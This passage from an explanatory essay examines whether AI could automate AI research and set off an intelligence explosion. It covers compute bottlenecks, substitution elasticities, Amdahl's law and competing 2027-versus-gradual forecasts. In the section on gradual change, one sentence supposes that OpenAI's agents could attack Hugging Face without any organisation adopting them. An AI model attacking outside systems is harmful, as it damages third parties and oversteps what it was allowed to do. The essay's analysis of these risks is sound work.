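Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Conversely, METR estimated that OpenAI's models had been getting better at predicting text four to ten times as fast in 2026 as in 2022 to 2025, but progress in their measured capabilities had not sped up nearly as much. A large gain in one kind of efficiency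 may therefore do little for an AI's ability to carry out research.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That could remain true even if training runs get smaller, because the final run uses only a small part of a lab's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent 10 percent of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

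### Do experiments need too many chips?

The simple model counts only labour as research effort, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas, usually by training models. A million AI researchers would achieve little if they spent most of their time waiting for chips. Critics of the intelligence explosion argue that extra researchers would soon add almost nothing.

The argument depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, every unit of research needs fixed amounts of both, so extra labour without extra chips is useless. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, for example by designing smaller experiments or picking better ones. The usual formula combines labour L and compute K like this, with equal weights:

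R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The next table shows what happens when a lab has far more labour but the same chips.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* explains the objection using the assumption in the third row. Under that assumption, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs could speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. That would still allow ten years of progress in four months.

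The condition for an explosion also depends on the elasticity, σ. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because labour provides only part of the research effort. In Greenblatt and Kwa's formula, where progress rises with labour to the power 0.55, r would have to exceed about 1.8. Only one central estimate in the earlier table is that high. If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

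Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on staff, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages during this time. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can replace labour.

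Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes for each other. Their second version accounted for the growth in frontier models by assuming that a lab needs enough compute for experiments close to the size of its best model. These experiments had become more expensive even though each operation had become cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra labour alone adds nothing.

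The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data also include only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests the real share was far higher. A constant error would not affect the first result, but if the share changed over time, both results could be wrong.

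Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Whitfill and Wu counter that the same method also improves the frontier model. If a lab uses all its compute to train its best model, a full-size experiment will still need just as much compute, though the resulting model will be more capable.

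Each argument is correct about a different kind of experiment. The disagreement is over whether small experiments are enough, and the evidence somewhat favours the sceptics. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson et al., 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that some discoveries need many chips at once even if they need few operations in total. One example is a new way of dividing training among thousands of chips, which nobody can test properly on ten.

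Compute has also played a large role in AI's history. Researchers had many of the field's founding ideas in the 1950s and 1960s but lacked the machines to use them, according to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*. But the amount of compute per researcher has since changed by orders of magnitude, and a shortage of compute or researchers has never stopped progress. That would be surprising if σ were close to 0 and experiments had stayed the same size, but less so if experiments grew with the supply of chips, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

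More compute can also make AI's contribution look bigger than it is. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the full version of Greenblatt's formula, in which progress also depends on research compute to the power 0.45. Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes an uplift of about 7.4 if compute stays on its old course, but an uplift of 3 if research compute also triples relative to that course. A lab whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did so, AI would account for less than half of its recent acceleration. METR was confident that compute did not cause the acceleration, but it was referring to compute for training models, not for experiments.

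### Amdahl's law

Labour can run into a similar limit if AI speeds up only some of the work. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when a share p of the work becomes s times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a project ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 8 days for AI's part and 20 for the rest, so it would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than 5 times as fast.

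| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 10 times as fast | Limit if that part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The law assumes that a project needs every part in fixed proportions. In research, doing more of one thing can sometimes make up for doing less of another. Tadepalli's model allows for this and puts the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.61. By that formula, if people still had to do 20 percent of the tasks, research could reach at most about 62 times its old speed, rather than 5 times.

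### Can AI remove the bottlenecks too?

The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that the slow part can be sped up too. When AI began to write code faster than people could review it, Anthropic built an automated reviewer. In the table, increasing the share of work that AI takes over from 80 to 95 percent raises the maximum speedup from 5 times to 20 times.

To estimate how quickly this could happen, Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, and uses the lengths of METR's tasks to represent research as a whole. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. If people did 20 percent of the work at first, they would do 8 percent after one doubling and about 3 percent after two.

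At that rate, humans would quickly stop being the bottleneck. Tadepalli finds that AI is probably gaining new research abilities fast enough for an explosion. It is less clear whether the computing power needed to run AI is falling fast enough, because the same chips have to do all the newly automated work. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, and computing power was the tighter constraint in 80 percent.

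The 49 percent depends on the ranges of values used in the simulations, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it doesn't address the main objection in the previous debate. In addition, it assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. Choosing a research direction might take an experienced person an hour, but AI agents that can complete a week of programming are still poor at it. If the last few percent of the work consists of such decisions, longer time horizons won't automate it.

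Some bottlenecks don't involve labour. Experiments designed by AI still need computing power to run, for example. More chips would help, and a company with better AI can earn more money to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model but expect it to be slower than the software loop. They cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. That is fast for most industries, but it would be too slow to keep up if software doubled every few weeks.

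They also roughly estimate whether the whole loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the ECI raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold increase. That is 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop appears too weak to sustain itself.

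This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. Staff probably overestimate their uplift, and Kwa's figure of 2.5 would give only 6 percent per point. But the 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the gain at sixfold, which would lower the threshold to about 9 percent, the same as the staff's figure, if everything else stayed the same. The gain per point is also an average over time, and a point gained in 2026 probably helped researchers more than one gained in early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out that it could soon sustain itself.

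The loop could also sustain itself only in a narrow area. AI might keep getting better at the checkable tasks involved in making algorithms more efficient, but improve more slowly at work that has no clear score. It would then improve quickly on benchmarks and in mathematics, while its effect on the wider economy stayed modest.

### What evidence would decide it?

Labs already have much of the missing data. They could publish the training compute of their recent models. They could also test each year's methods at the previous year's scale, as Davidson proposes, to show how much progress remains when compute is held constant. And they could say how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on running agents, although OpenAI has said that coding agents' share of its research compute grew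 100-fold in six months.

If r turned out to be well below 1 on such data, a lasting software explosion would be unlikely even with plenty of chips. A value well above 1 would not resolve the compute objection, and historical data may never be enough to do so, because labour, chips and model size all grew together.

Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments. A lab could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, and see how much progress each makes. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI agents. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

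Doubling a team's labour may be too small a change to give a clear answer. By the equal-weights formula, twice the labour with the same chips would raise research effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, and by 47 percent if it is 2.58. Research is so unpredictable that a lab would need a great many teams to detect that difference. Ten times the labour would raise research effort 1.8-fold in the first case and 4.6-fold in the second. A lab could make a change that large by giving a team ten times as many agents, though it could not easily do so with people.

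## How soon do experts expect it, and why do they disagree?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. On one 2026 panel, the median expert did not expect AI to outperform strong professionals in every desk job until 2050. These forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. The rest of the gap comes from disagreements about research judgement, compute, whether the recent acceleration will last, and how quickly new AI abilities will change the wider world.

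### The case for 2027

The most detailed case for an early date comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

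In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, which is close to full RSI. This forecast is much earlier than the group's previous ones. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the system soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group now also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

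The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
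| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but most of the methods behind them rely on data from Anthropic. If that data is misleading, most of the dates are wrong in the same direction. METR said it would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80 percent of that, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.2 times, not 1.7.

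The group's own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November, even with its most aggressive settings. The model may be wrong, as the group believes, or the estimate of 1.7 may be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no strong conclusion.

Cotra reaches a similar date with a simpler argument. She estimates that AI has made Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive. Better models should speed them up further, which would bring the next models sooner. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

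That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- METR's estimate is about right, and AI is the main cause of the acceleration.
- Labour and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms.
- Each generation of models increases researchers' productivity by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

The last assumption is the most demanding. By Cotra's own reasoning, AI's uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress. If it stayed at ten, progress would slow.

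The result also depends heavily on how quickly the pace of progress rises. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old rate. If the pace stays there, the next 12 months will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles every six months, they will bring about 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, almost 11. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also argues that small differences in acceleration matter a lot. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

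The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. He changed his mind partly because AI had progressed in areas where its answers can be checked, such as mathematics.

Others take a fast scenario seriously without predicting it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) brought together the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. They warn that a year's worth of advances could happen in weeks, but call this far from certain (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Limited compute, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could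 all prevent it.

### The case for gradual change

Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast AI transforms society will be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They called AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which also had enormous effects.

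In medicine, for example, Kapoor and colleagues agree that slow clinical trials would hold up new drugs, but they also want to know what would make trials faster, such as more testing by computer simulation or different rules. They criticise forecasts that assume a superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles.

This view is compatible with an early date for RSI. Because the code, the chips and the first users are all inside one company, a lab could automate its research in 2027 while hospitals and courts hardly changed for years. The argument is strongest for benefits that institutions have to deliver and weaker for some dangers. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face without any organisation having to adopt them first. Kapoor and colleagues take such risks seriously, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

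### The case for doubt

John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, thinks recursive self-improvement in a modest sense has been going on for years. But he told the Associated Press that attempts to have AI train and improve other AI systems have produced minor improvements, not big creative leaps.

Some of the researchers Field interviewed gave reasons why the leaps might not come. Labs can't easily collect training data for ideas that change a field, because such ideas are rare and even experienced researchers can't reliably recognise them in advance. Labs also have no answer key showing which hypotheses will prove fruitful. On this view, inventing a new approach takes a different kind of ability from those today's models have, and more of the same training won't produce it.

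Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replied to Thickstun in the same article that the labs are now much closer to bigger leaps. He pointed to Anthropic's charts of how much research Claude does, but these measure the amount of work, not its originality. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later is better evidence against the doubters, since mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. It doesn't fully refute them, because a computer could check the proof but can't check a new research direction in the same way.

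Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to the whole framework. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they trace today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it "a scandal" that this dream still shapes the debate. But the history of an idea doesn't show whether it is true, and Good's argument is decades older than that fiction.

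### What researchers say in private

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Sixteen, including many of those who were worried, expressed scepticism about explosive growth at some point in the interview. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers.

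Interviewees mentioned compute more than any other limit, in 11 interviews. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas, and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviewees suggested several reasons. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join a lab, where they see recent progress up close and watch it exceed expectations. Labs also have investors to impress, which gives their researchers an incentive to believe in the technology, while academic culture rewards criticism.

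The study is more useful for these arguments than for its percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most of the 25 who agreed had worked on related subjects or been personally recommended. Claude also sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the main charts, including the one on risk.

One interviewee suggested watching for a milestone: AI that could complete a 40-hour task, which then seemed about five doublings in task length away. By November 2026, the best models had roughly reached that length in METR's tests, but people were still directing the research at the labs. AI therefore seems to reach this milestone before it fully automates research.

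CSET found similar divisions at a workshop in July 2025. The experts there agreed that labs were already using AI to speed up their research, but disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. The workshop report, published in January 2026, warned that it might be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

### What forecasting panels predict

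METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. This meant that AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms.

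The median specialist gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When they imagined AI that did better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the two groups almost agreed, with specialists at 20.5 percent and superforecasters at 18. But the study had only 18 participants, and only one of the specialists had a doctorate in computer science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) used these figures to show that experts disagree, so that well-known claim depends partly on this study.

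In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had worked with METR on the pilot, asked another panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

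AI could take over AI research long before it could outperform good lawyers and therapists, so these dates are not forecasts of RSI. The difference in questions explains only part of the disagreement, because the AI Futures Project's second milestone is just as broad, and the project sees a substantial chance of reaching it before 2028. The panel also answered before METR's assessment and the autumn's results in mathematics.

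| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same | A little under 50 percent in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
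| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| METR's pilot study, 2025 | Two years of progress at three times the 2018–2024 pace, before 2029 | 20 percent (specialists), 8 percent (superforecasters) |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that small changes in the wording of expert surveys can produce very different answers, and that optimists may be more likely to take part. It also reports that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

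### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

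The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the guess was about 28 years too late. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.

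Todd blames part of his error on uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. In early 2025 nobody knew, so his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and the same question has come up again.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as their scenario had predicted, and the two later raised that figure to about 75 percent. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change and said they felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, less than three months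 later, they changed their forecasts dramatically, and the new dates could move just as far.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that benchmark scores will rise slowly. It is weaker evidence about RSI, because most of the scored questions concerned revenue or tasks with checkable answers. Forecasts of wider effects have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

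### Where the views part

According to CSET, new data alone may not resolve these disagreements, because people with different views also make different assumptions about how AI research works. One person can see Claude leading 26 percent of Anthropic's research as a step towards 100 percent, while another sees Claude as a better tool. Saying in advance what would count as evidence is therefore useful.

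**Can labs train research judgement?** In the typical run of the AI Futures Project's full model that matches METR's estimate, AI has the research judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, or with Anthropic's finding that Claude rarely improved on its researchers' strong decisions. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research with newer models. If expert reviewers began to accept the papers in 2027, that would favour the fast view, whereas continued failures despite rising benchmark scores would favour the doubters.

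**Does compute limit research?** Forethought argues that AI could improve dramatically within months even with a fixed amount of computing power, but it also lists compute among the main obstacles. If a lab's algorithms improved faster and faster while its compute for experiments grew no faster than before, that would be the best evidence that AI labour can make up for scarce chips. If algorithmic progress sped up only at labs that also greatly increased their experiment compute, that would favour the view that compute limits research. To check, outside evaluators would need figures that labs now keep secret.

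**Will the measured acceleration last?** Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, though readers can't check the redacted evidence. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if the pace keeps rising, while the AI Futures Project's straight-line method assumes only that the recent pace continues. If METR repeated its assessment in late 2027 and found progress at four times the old rate, that would support Cotra's extrapolation. A rate still near twice the old one would count against rapid compounding, and a fall towards the old rate would suggest that the acceleration was temporary.

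**Do new abilities quickly change the wider world?** Disagreement on this question may be the hardest to resolve. In METR's pilot, the specialists' median forecast gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, a more than 18 percent chance. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. Productivity growth in the industries that use AI most would be a useful sign in 2027. If it rose far above its usual rate soon after a large jump in capabilities, Kapoor and colleagues would have underestimated how fast organisations can adapt. If it barely changed, that would support their view that the wider effects come slowly, but it wouldn't show that AI research inside the labs had slowed.
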